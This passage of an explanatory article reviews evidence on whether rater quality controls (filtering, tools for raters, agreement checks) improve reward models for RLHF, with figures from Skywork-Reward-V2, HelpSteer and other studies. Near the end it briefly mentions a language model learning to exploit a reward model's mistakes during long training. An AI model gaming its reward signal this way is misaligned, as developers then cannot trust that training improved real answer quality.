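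Another option is to discard doubtful pairs. Gao and colleagues dropped pairs whose two responses the gold judge rated as close. When errors were concentrated on close pairs, a suitable threshold removed more than half of the data and still improved the trained model. Filtering didn't help against uniform flips, which are equally common among the remaining pairs. A real developer has no gold judge, so filtering would probably work less well in practice.

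Pan and colleagues compare each label with the labels on similar responses and ignore labels that don't fit. On PKU-SafeRLHF with some labels deliberately flipped, this reduced the reward model's squared error from 0.089 to 0.057. The language model improved less. Its safety score on HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745 with one base model and from 0.953 to 0.965 with another.

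The method assumes that correct labels are more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail if the noise resembles a genuine pattern. Raters who all favour long answers would produce such noise, and the method might then discard the labels of the few raters who noticed that the long answer was wrong.

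## Which controls have been shown to improve reward models?

A check on raters is worth paying for only if it leads to a better model. A team could test this by having raters label similar pairs with and without the check, training a reward model on each set of labels, and comparing the two models on test data that the check did not affect. Very few teams have published such a comparison, and the clearest one tested a way to help raters rather than a way to check them.

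### Search engines and chatbots for raters

*Skywork-Reward-V2* began with a reward model trained on a filtered public dataset. That model averaged 71.0 across public benchmarks, most of which measure how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

Raters then labelled more pairs in three ways. In one, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. In another, they also saw notes that language models had written about the pair. The notes gave the type of task, whether the question had an objective answer, how controversial the choice was, what the user seemed to want, and a guideline for judging. For the savings question described earlier, the guideline might be to check that the monthly payments add up to £1,800.

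For the remaining pairs, raters had the notes and also followed a full protocol that required them to look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the final choice themselves.

| What raters had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | — |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
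| Notes and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Notes, search engines, chatbots and the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The researchers used a separate set of pairs for each method so that raters couldn't remember their earlier answers. They matched the sets on type of task, objectivity and controversy. Before the experiment, they also trained a reward model on each set and found that the scores differed by no more than 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from bare labels is smaller than that, so those labels may have added nothing. The notes added another 0.7 points, only slightly more than the possible difference between sets. The last 2.1 points, from the tools and the protocol, are much harder to attribute to differences between the sets.

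The same raters used all three methods, so differences between people can't explain the results, but practice might. If the raters began with bare labels and finished with the full protocol, they had more experience by the time they used the tools. Having half of them work in the opposite order would have controlled for this. The project also had fewer than 20 raters, including some of the paper's authors, who may have worked more carefully than hired raters would.

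The protocol changed several things at once, so it's unclear from the result whether search engines, chatbots or stricter instructions helped most. To save time, the project also had language models check many of the objective pairs in advance and mark responses as correct or incorrect. Raters may simply accept these verdicts, as reviewers often do when they can see an earlier label. Many benchmark answers also come from AI models or automatic checks, so labels that lean towards a chatbot's opinion could score well for that reason. However, curating the data with AI judges alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, which suggests that copying a chatbot would not have produced most of the gain.

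The tools probably helped most where raters lacked knowledge. The researchers took pairs that people had already labelled under the protocol, relabelled them by other methods, and counted how often the labels matched.

| Who labelled the pairs again | Match on objective pairs | Match on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models and people together | 87% | 77% |
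| AI models and people, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

People working with AI models did six points better than people working alone on objective pairs, but only one point better on subjective ones. A search engine can answer factual questions, such as who is president, but not questions of taste, such as which goldfish poem is better. The comparison somewhat favours the combined methods, because the original labels came from people who had used similar tools.

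The experiment therefore supports giving raters tools for questions with checkable answers. It doesn't show that tools reduce carelessness. About three-quarters of the project's pairs were objective, so the benefit could be much smaller on a dataset of poems and jokes.

### What human labels add to AI labelling

The project also used the human labels to guide AI judges. For each new pair, the software found similar human-labelled pairs and showed them to the judges as examples. The judges then labelled far more pairs than the raters could. The three-way experiment included this step, so part of the 3.2-point gain may have come from better AI labels, and a developer who trained only on the human labels might see a different gain.

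In a related experiment, human curation added 2.3 points, the largest gain of any step, and showing the AI judges similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9. The researchers also tracked the process over eight rounds, with and without human guidance. Without it, AI judges and the current reward model decided which pairs to keep.

| Training data after eight rounds | With human guidance | Without human guidance |
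|---|---|---|
| Pairs that passed the filter | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| The same pairs, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 | 74.5 |

The same data with no filtering scored 72.2. The researchers report that human guidance adds eight to nine points, based on comparing the two versions that include reversed labels. The difference between the two versions that only filter is 4.8 points.

Reversing the discarded labels raised the score by four points with human guidance but by only 0.3 without it. In most earlier rounds without guidance, reversing labels lowered the score. Developers therefore need some trustworthy human labels before they can safely correct the rest automatically.

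The team produced about 2,000 to 3,000 human labels a week for roughly nine months, or around 100,000 in total, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. The results suggest that a modest number of carefully made labels can improve millions of cheaper ones, but they don't show which checks a vendor needs to get careful labels.

These experiments measured only the reward model, but the team also used its finished reward models to train language models. A version of Llama 3.1 averaged 33.2 on four tests of chatbot answers before this training and 40.9 after it. Training with an older Skywork reward model of similar size lowered the average to 31.6. The finished reward model had many advantages besides better human labels, so the comparison supports the pipeline as a whole rather than any one part.

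The MultiPref dataset comes from research on whether to send each pair of responses to a person or to an AI judge. Routing pairs well may improve a reward model, but it changes who supplies the labels, so this research can't show whether gold items or reviewers improve the labels that people supply.

### Several raters on each pair

HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3, are among the most carefully checked public datasets of human preferences. Several raters judged each pair, more raters joined when the first ones disagreed, and the developers removed outlying labels. To find out whether removing those labels improved reward models, someone would have to train one model on the final labels and another on the same pairs with the outlying labels left in.

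The available scores compare whole datasets instead. The Skywork researchers trained the same kind of reward model separately on dozens of public datasets, including these five. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model, and Chatbot Arena's come from website visitors who compare anonymous chatbots.

| Training data | Average over seven benchmarks | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
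| HelpSteer | 61.7 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | 61.7 | 69.4 |

HelpSteer3 produced a better reward model than HelpSteer2, but the datasets contain different prompts and responses, so better quality control is only one possible reason. UltraFeedback, which used no human raters, did slightly better on average.

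Training on the Chatbot Arena data produced a poor average score but the best predictions of how visitors to the site vote. Part of this advantage must come from training and testing on votes from the same site. Still, a developer who wants to predict what ordinary users like and one who wants correct mathematics could reach opposite conclusions about these datasets.

The choice of benchmark can also mislead a developer who wants general improvement. HelpSteer3 beat UltraFeedback by about two points on RewardBench, the best-known benchmark, but was slightly worse on average across benchmarks. The Skywork researchers compared 31 reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench were not consistently better on newer tests than those scoring about 80. Someone testing a control should therefore use several benchmarks and choose them before seeing the results.

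### Removing careless users

*Users as Annotators* tests the effect of discarding labels from users who seem careless, based on how often they prefer the stronger of two models.

The software estimates each person's effort rate iteratively, much as Dawid and Skene's method estimates accuracy. In the main experiments, the researchers ranked 400 users by estimated effort and kept labels only from the top 80%.

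These simulated users each labelled up to 50 pairs. A reward model made their careful choices, and the rest were random. The researchers then trained language models on the labels with DPO and measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of the starting model.

The experiments covered two populations of users. In the first, a fifth of users judged 20% of pairs carefully, and the rest judged 98% carefully. In the second, the share of pairs judged carefully varied smoothly across users and averaged 75%. The table shows win rates after training on all users' labels and after filtering.

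| Model and source of prompts | One-fifth very careless | Effort varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 63%, then 67% | 58%, then 64% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 67%, then 73% | 67%, then 68% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 52%, then 56% | 51%, then 52% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 58%, then 66% | 56%, then 60% |

Filtering raised the win rate by one to eight points. The arithmetic in the previous section may explain the gain for the population with very careless users. The average effort rate in that population is about 0.82, so on close pairs the full dataset contains about 68% as much information as the same number of clean labels. If the filter removed exactly the careless fifth, each remaining label would contain 96% as much information as a clean one, and together they would contain about 77% as much as a full set of clean labels.

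For the other population, the same calculation predicts that even a perfect ranking would reduce the total from 56% to about 52%, because many of the removed users were only slightly less careful than those who stayed. The simulated win rates still rose. Some of the smaller gains may be chance, since the results have no error margins, or wrong labels may harm DPO more than this simple measure suggests.

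In another experiment, the same model wrote both responses, so the filter could not infer users' effort from their choices and in effect removed users at random. The win rate stayed at 59%. When the researchers instead filtered by users' true effort rates, the win rate reached 67%. This suggests that the gains came from finding the careless users, and that losing a fifth of the labels did little harm by itself.

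Tightening the filter eventually made the model worse because it left too little data. Keeping the top 80% of users worked best when the average effort rate was 75%, but a stricter filter did better when the average was 50%. A vendor can't choose a good cut-off without some idea of how many of its raters are careless.

The design may also overstate how well filtering works in practice. The simulated users behaved exactly as the filter's formula assumes. The reward model that supplied their careful choices also judged the trained models' answers, so the test measured agreement with a single, consistent set of preferences. On separate tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, filtering raised Qwen's scores by 0.4 to 2.5 points, but the results for Llama were mixed.

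Real users also have different tastes. Someone who likes short answers might often choose the weaker model because it writes less, and the filter would classify that person as careless. Differences in subject can cause a similar problem, since the stronger model may have a large advantage in chemistry and almost none in poetry. The researchers suggest grouping users by subject and estimating the stronger model's advantage separately for each group.

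In the closest test with real raters, which OpenAI ran in 2020, excluding labels from raters who agreed less often with others did not improve the reward model. OpenAI had already dismissed its weakest raters, which may have left little room for improvement.

### Discarding pairs with a reward model

A developer can also judge the pairs rather than the raters. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an existing reward model, FsfairX, to score both responses in every pair of five public datasets. In four datasets, the preferred response received the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The fifth, which contained only code, had fewer mismatches, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to see.

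They then built a smaller dataset. They first kept only pairs whose prompt was clear and not very easy, and whose preferred response FsfairX also scored higher. They then removed duplicates and the pairs whose preferred responses had the lowest scores. This left about 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets.

The researchers trained eight language models on each dataset with DPO and averaged their results on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions. Models trained on the smaller dataset scored only about 0.2 points higher on average than those trained on TuluDPO, and two of the eight scored lower. Much of the Llama model's improvement came from a large gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while its coding scores fell slightly.

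The researchers suspected that the filter had removed useful instruction-following examples. They added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs that passed the score check, then 3,000 other pairs with high-scoring responses but less polished prompts. The resulting dataset, UltraMix, beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by about 1.6 points on average. Most of the improvement therefore came after the researchers relaxed the filter and corrected the task mixture.

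That step may have changed more than Djuhera and colleagues describe. They mention only additions, but according to the paper's breakdown by source, UltraMix contains about 17,000 fewer pairs from UltraFeedback than the first version did. Removing duplicates may explain the difference, because TuluDPO overlaps heavily with UltraFeedback. They also report that no single filter was enough. Their results support selecting training data carefully, but they are weak evidence that a label is bad when it disagrees with a reward model.

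The Skywork project tested that idea more directly. Different reward models would keep the labels on some pairs and reverse them on others, and people judged samples of both.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
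| Two models from the human-guided pipeline | 86% | 92% |

If the older 8-billion-parameter model reversed 100 labels, it would correct about 57 and make 43 wrong. The two newer models together would correct 92 and make eight wrong. One of the newer models was trained only on pairs that people had verified, which is another way a small set of careful labels can improve a large dataset.

FsfairX scores a few points lower than the older Skywork models on the Skywork team's benchmarks, so many of the pairs it rejected may have been labeled correctly. A developer with an ordinary reward model should discard doubtful pairs or have a person review them rather than reverse their labels, because reversing a correct label adds an error, whereas discarding the pair only loses an example.

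### Checks that nobody seems to have tested this way

No published study seems to have compared reward models trained on preference annotations collected with and without one of the main quality controls: gold items, attention checks, hidden duplicates, spot audits, reviewer tiers and calibration sessions. Research on these controls measures other results, such as how accurately people draw boxes around faces or how closely examiners match an expert panel.

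Vendors may have run such trials privately, but small effects would make them difficult. In Wu's experiment, swapping 10% of labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by 0.9 points, so a check that reduced errors from 10% to 5% might raise it by about half a point. If two reward models disagreed on a tenth of the pairs in a test, the test would need about 31,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in accuracy. RewardBench has 2,985. Accuracy can also vary by chance between training runs on the same labels. A small trial that finds no effect therefore doesn't show that a check is useless, and this applies to OpenAI's 2020 result too.

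A fair trial would also give both groups the same budget, because checks take up paid labeling time. If one item in 20 is gold, the budget yields 5% fewer useful labels. For random errors on close pairs, reducing the error rate from 10% to about 9% would offset this loss. That is a small improvement, but the estimate leaves out the cost of writing gold items and replacing raters.

A full second review that doubles the cost of each label must reduce the error rate much more, from 20% to below 8%, unless it corrects errors that raters share. The reviewer in the earlier worked example reduced it only to 12%.

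The table lists the downstream evidence for each control. A controlled trial here means a comparison with and without the control on the same or closely matched data.

| Control | Type of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines, chatbots and a full protocol for raters | Controlled trial, *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 3.2-point gain, against 0.4 for bare labels |
| Notes and a guideline for each pair | Controlled trial, *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 1.1-point gain, possibly due partly to differences between the sets |
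| Human-labelled examples to guide AI judges | Controlled trial, *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 79.0 with human guidance, 74.2 without |
| Removing raters who agree less with others | Controlled trial, OpenAI (2020) | No improvement |
| Closer supervision and regular feedback | Before-and-after comparison, OpenAI (2019 and 2020) | Better summaries, but much else changed |
| Discarding pairs that a reward model disputes | Before-and-after comparison, Djuhera and colleagues | About 0.2 points at first, 1.6 after other changes |
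| Removing users with low estimated effort | Simulation, *Users as Annotators* | Win rate up by one to eight points |
| Extra raters on disputed pairs, with outlying labels removed | None found | — |
| Gold items | None found | — |
| Attention checks | None found | — |
| Hidden duplicates | None found | — |
| Spot audits and reviewer tiers | None found | — |
| Calibration sessions | None found | — |

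## Which controls raise agreement without improving the reward model?

Most of the usual controls have not been tested in downstream trials, and a rise in agreement is only weak evidence that they work. Kappa depends on how clear the pairs are as well as on how much effort raters make, so a vendor can raise it by choosing clearer pairs, even if the raters are no more careful. A vendor can also raise it by getting raters to copy one another or by dismissing those who disagree.

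### Dropping contested pairs

Suppose half of a batch of 1,000 pairs is clear (95% of careful people prefer the same response) and half is ambiguous (60% do). Two careful raters judge every pair and agree on about 71% of them. The vendor drops the pairs they disagree on and reports 100% agreement on the rest. But a third careful rater would match the remaining labels only about 80% of the time, because 260 of the roughly 712 remaining pairs are ambiguous ones on which the first two raters happened to agree.

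The surviving labels also exaggerate people's preferences. If a share p of careful people prefers a response, its share of the labels on pairs where two raters agree is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

This squares the odds, which doubles the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. On the ambiguous pairs, support for the popular response rises from 60% to 69%, and the gap rises from 0.41 to 0.81. A reward model trained on these labels will be more confident about these pairs without any new information about them.

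The original public release of HelpSteer2 filters out pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues used the full set of about 12,000 pairs for their study of diverging preferences. They trained one reward model on scores combined across raters. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the winner, and by nearly as much, 1.34 points, when each response had raters who strongly preferred it.

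Training a standard reward model on every rater's label, instead of a combined one, did not enable it to reliably tell pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. A model that predicts a range of scores for each response did better, raising the AUC on this task by 0.16. A developer can't train such a model properly if the vendor has already deleted the pairs that raters disagreed on.

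Dropping close pairs can still help when the errors are concentrated on them, as in the simulation by Gao and colleagues.

### Easier pairs, forced consensus and missing dissenters

A developer can reduce disagreement between raters by comparing its current model with a much weaker one. If p rises from 0.7 to 0.95, agreement between careful raters rises from 58% to 90.5%, and kappa from 0.16 to 0.81. But each label then provides less than a quarter as much information about the size of the score gap, and an existing reward model would probably already rank most of these pairs correctly.

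Forced consensus is more expensive. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer the first response, and two raters who disagree must talk until one gives way. Agreement rises from 52% to 100%. If each rater is equally likely to give way, the chance that the final label favours the first response is

p² + p(1 − p) = p

The vendor has paid two raters to meet and agree on a label, but that label is exactly as informative as one rater's first answer. If the same rater always gives way, every final label is the other rater's opinion. Discussion is more useful when someone can point to a fact, such as the wrong sum in the savings plan.

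Removing dissenting raters raises agreement faster. Suppose eight of ten raters prefer detailed answers and two prefer short ones. When two responses differ only in length, 64% of the possible pairs of raters agree on which is better. Dismissing the two dissenters raises that to 100%, but it exaggerates the majority's preference just as giving the dissenters' labels no weight would.

The loss may be hard to notice. In the PluriHarms data, filtering out inconsistent raters would mostly remove lenient ones, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. A vendor could therefore check that the remaining raters had the same mix of ages and politics and still miss the shift towards strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency has the weaknesses described earlier, and they say nobody yet knows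 whether such filtering improves a reward model.

### Teaching a surface rule

A shared shortcut is probably the most damaging of these, because a reward model can learn it easily. Suppose all careful people would agree on every pair, and the longer response is better in 60% of them. One group of raters guesses on a fifth of the items. Another group left a calibration session believing it should always choose the longer response. The table assumes that each group supplies enough labels for a reward model to learn any pattern in them.

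| Raters | Agreement between raters | Reward model's accuracy on these raters' labels | Reward model's accuracy on careful outsiders' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess on 20% of items | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| Always choose the longer response | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The second group looks better on both figures that a vendor would normally report. Only the last column shows the problem, and collecting that data requires paying outsiders.

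### When the same filter cleans the test labels

Filtering can also make a reward model look better without improving it, even if every rater is careful. On the mixed batch of 1,000 pairs, a reward model that always picks the more popular response matches a single rater's label 77.5% of the time, and no reward model could do better. Removing the test pairs on which two raters disagreed raises the same model's score to about 89%.

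A developer who starts filtering all new data, then compares this month's test score with last month's, will see an unchanged reward model gain 11 points. For a valid comparison, the developer needs to score the old and new reward models on the same set of unfiltered test pairs.

Scoring both models on the same filtered pairs can still rank the worse one higher. Suppose the developer drops every test pair whose label contradicts an older reward model. A new model that copies the old one will then score 100% and beat a model that learned to correct the old one's mistakes.

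Developers often evaluate a reward model indirectly, by training a language model with it and asking people what they think of the answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval is then both the training signal and the test signal, so failures in one will tend to accompany failures in the other. If people are persuaded by confident nonsense when they label, they will probably be persuaded by it again when they judge the trained model's answers.

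Filtering is justified for some test sets. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing contested pairs from benchmarks that use AI judges, because the judges penalised models for refusing or asking for clarification even where people were split. The score then covers only pairs people agree on, which is fine if the developer says so.

### Random errors and patterned ones

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, used a simulation to measure how far a test score can be from the true score. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and a true label from a set of five, then corrupted the labels as a human coder might. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels. They did this for 200 versions of the corrupted data, with kappas from 0 to 1.

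When the errors were random, the network was better than its test score suggested, even at very low kappas. It had not learned the errors, so its correct answers were marked wrong wherever the test label was wrong. When the simulated coder overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test counted those mistakes as correct, so at lower kappas the network's score was too high.

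The kappa below which scores became inflated depended on how well the feature predicted the true label. When the relationship was very strong, scores were inflated only below about 0.55. When it was moderate or strong, inflation appeared at kappas the field considered tolerable, roughly 0.67 to 0.8. When it was weak, inflation could appear even above 0.8. Choosing between two competent chatbot answers seems closer to the weak case, since the differences that matter are often subtle, but nobody has measured this.

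The simulation is very simple, but the pattern held with Krippendorff's alpha in place of kappa and with larger and smaller datasets.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest a check for patterned errors. The supervisor takes only the items on which two coders disagreed and tests whether their labels are related. Random disagreement should leave them unrelated. The check fails for a choice between two responses, because on a disputed pair one coder's label always determines the other's.

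A preference team can adapt the idea by counting how often a rater chose the longer response on disputed pairs. If two raters differ only by chance, each should choose it about half the time. A rater who chose it in 150 of 200 disputed pairs favors length much more than the other rater, since chance would rarely produce more than 114. The team can use the same count to check for a preference for bullet points or for responses on the left side of the screen. The count can't detect a habit that both raters share, because they won't dispute the pairs where they both follow it.

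### Judges who disagree can still rank systems

Research on search engines is more reassuring about low agreement. Researchers compare search engines using queries for which people have judged which documents are relevant, and these judgements vary widely from person to person. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether this variation changes which engine scores higher.

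Slides from NIST, the US standards agency, describe three independent sets of judgements for 48 queries. Scoring the same search systems against different combinations of these judgements hardly changed the systems' rankings. NIST's *Stability of Laboratory Tests* gives an average Kendall correlation of 0.938 between rankings, so two rankings put about 97% of system pairs in the same order on average.

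Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's exercise on a newer collection with eight academics as judges. Agreement was much lower. Of the documents that either judge marked relevant, the share that both marked relevant was 0.15, compared with 0.36 for Voorhees. The correlation between rankings was still 0.897.

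However, some systems did much worse under the new judgements, and the rankings of proprietary language models and of systems trained to imitate them could fluctuate greatly. Parry and colleagues think some systems may have become fitted to the original judges' opinions over years of development against one collection. A reward model could similarly become fitted to the opinions of the people who label a developer's permanent test set.

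For preference annotation, the search results suggest that a test set with low agreement can still show which of two reward models is better, as long as the judges' errors don't favour one of them. A developer therefore has little reason to delete contested test pairs just to make the labels look cleaner. The results are much weaker evidence about training data, and NIST's slide leaves open how disagreement affects systems with a "strong learning component".

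### Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

Even a gain in accuracy measured on untouched labels may not improve the language model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the gold judge and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they improved a language model with the substitute and measured how much of the improvement available from the gold judge this achieved.

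The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n selection, where the reward model picks the best of several responses, and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different language models. The setup probably strengthened the correlation, because the reward models differed mainly in how many randomly flipped labels they were trained on. The correlation could be weaker among reward models that differ in their biases, such as how much they favour longer responses.

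The choice of test prompts also mattered. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated with best-of-n results on mathematics at 0.61, while accuracy on ordinary chat prompts correlated at only 0.29.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy does not measure how much a reward model's scores differ among the responses that the language model is likely to write. Reinforcement learning has little to learn from when this spread, called the reward variance, is small. The paper proves a lower limit on training time that is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so the limit doubles if the variance falls to an eighth of its value.

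Researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of response pairs, some written by the language model they were about to improve and some by other models. They also built a reward model that ranked every pair perfectly but gave all responses similar scores.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
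| All pairs from the language model | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Half from the language model | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| No pairs from the language model | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, similar scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The reward model that ranked responses perfectly improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, real improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The negative correlation should be interpreted cautiously because the set includes the perfect ranker, whose reward variance the researchers had deliberately reduced.

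The reward model in the third row is more relevant to a vendor. It had the best accuracy of the three trained reward models on other models' responses, so it would have scored highest on a test built from them. But reward models that were strong on other models' text and weak on the language model's own worked poorly for training it. This is a reason to distrust an improvement that comes from switching to easier pairs of other models' responses. Another reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment can't show how raters would have handled either kind of pair.

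Dropping contested pairs widens score gaps, but this may not help much with variance, because Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before training. A filter that doubles every gap makes no difference after rescaling.

Accuracy still matters. With longer training, the benefits of an inaccurate reward model level off sooner and may reverse, as the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For best-of-n selection, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes counting mistakes according to how much harm they do in training. This measure usually predicted the language model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

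### What agreement is good for

Agreement is still worth tracking, mainly because it exposes serious failures at little cost and within hours, much faster than any downstream test. Suppose a software update swaps the two buttons for half of the raters. On pairs with p = 0.9, agreement would fall from 82% to 50%. A hundred double-labelled pairs would clearly show the drop, and at 50 cents a label, the second set of labels would cost $50.

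It can also reveal instructions that people read in different ways, which hidden duplicates miss.

Very low agreement on clear pairs is strong evidence that raters are guessing. If careful people would always choose the same response, and two raters who take equal care agree only 60% of the time, the effort model implies that each is guessing on about 55% of the items. On ambiguous pairs, even good raters may not agree much more than 60% of the time.

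A rise in agreement is stronger evidence of better labels when little else has changed. If the same people judge similar pairs under the same instructions, without seeing one another's answers, greater care is a likely explanation. If so, the reward model should also benefit, because careful labels contain more information. The rise is much weaker evidence if the vendor also changed the mix of pairs, replaced a third of the team or held a session on how to break ties.

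### A trial that would settle the matter

To test any one control directly, a developer could first randomly assign comparable batches of pairs to two arms, one with the control and one without. Some controls change the raters themselves. A calibration session, for example, can still affect a rater's judgments in later batches, so a trial of calibration would have to assign raters at random too.

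Both arms should have the same budget. With $50,000 and a price of 50 cents per label, the arm without gold items gets 100,000 labels. If writing the answer keys costs $2,000 and one item in 20 is gold, the arm with gold items gets about 91,200 labels on non-gold items.

The developer would train several reward models in each arm with different random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the data. Resampling the batches for each seed would also show how much the results depend on which raters and pairs an arm got.

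The test labels should come from outside raters who have read the original instructions but did not work in either arm or attend any of its sessions. Pairs that raters disagree on should stay in the test set. The prompts should resemble those the developer will use the reward model on, given what Wen and colleagues found about mathematics.

The number of test pairs depends on how often the two reward models differ. If exactly one of them is right on a share d of the pairs, and the accuracy gain is g, an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level takes about

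n = 7.84 × d / g²

To detect a one-point gain when the models differ on 10% of pairs, the developer needs about 7,800 test pairs. This estimate excludes variation between training runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of half a point across seeds, the trial needs roughly eight seeds in each arm and twice as many test pairs.

Errors in the test labels shrink the measured gain, so the trial needs more pairs to detect it. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, the number of pairs needed rises from the original 7,800 to about 22,000. At 50 cents each, those labels would cost $11,000, though expert labels would cost far more. Lambert's example of a small annotation contract was $500,000, so a large developer could afford the trial.

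Best-of-n selection is a second test, closer to how developers use reward models. A language model writes 16 responses to each new prompt, and the reward model from each arm selects the one it scores highest. Where the selections differ, outside raters choose between them without knowing which arm each came from. If the raters favour the controlled arm 55% of the time, about 800 comparisons will usually detect the difference. If they favour it 53% of the time, about 2,200 are needed. A developer that uses reinforcement learning should also train a language model with the reward model from each arm, since best-of-n won't reveal whether a reward model's scores differ too little between responses to be useful for training.

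The developer should report agreement in both arms next to these results. If the control raises agreement by ten points but the 95% interval for the accuracy gain runs from −0.2 to 0.3 points, the control has barely improved the reward model, if at all. An interval from −1 to 1.5 points would mean only that the trial was too small to tell.
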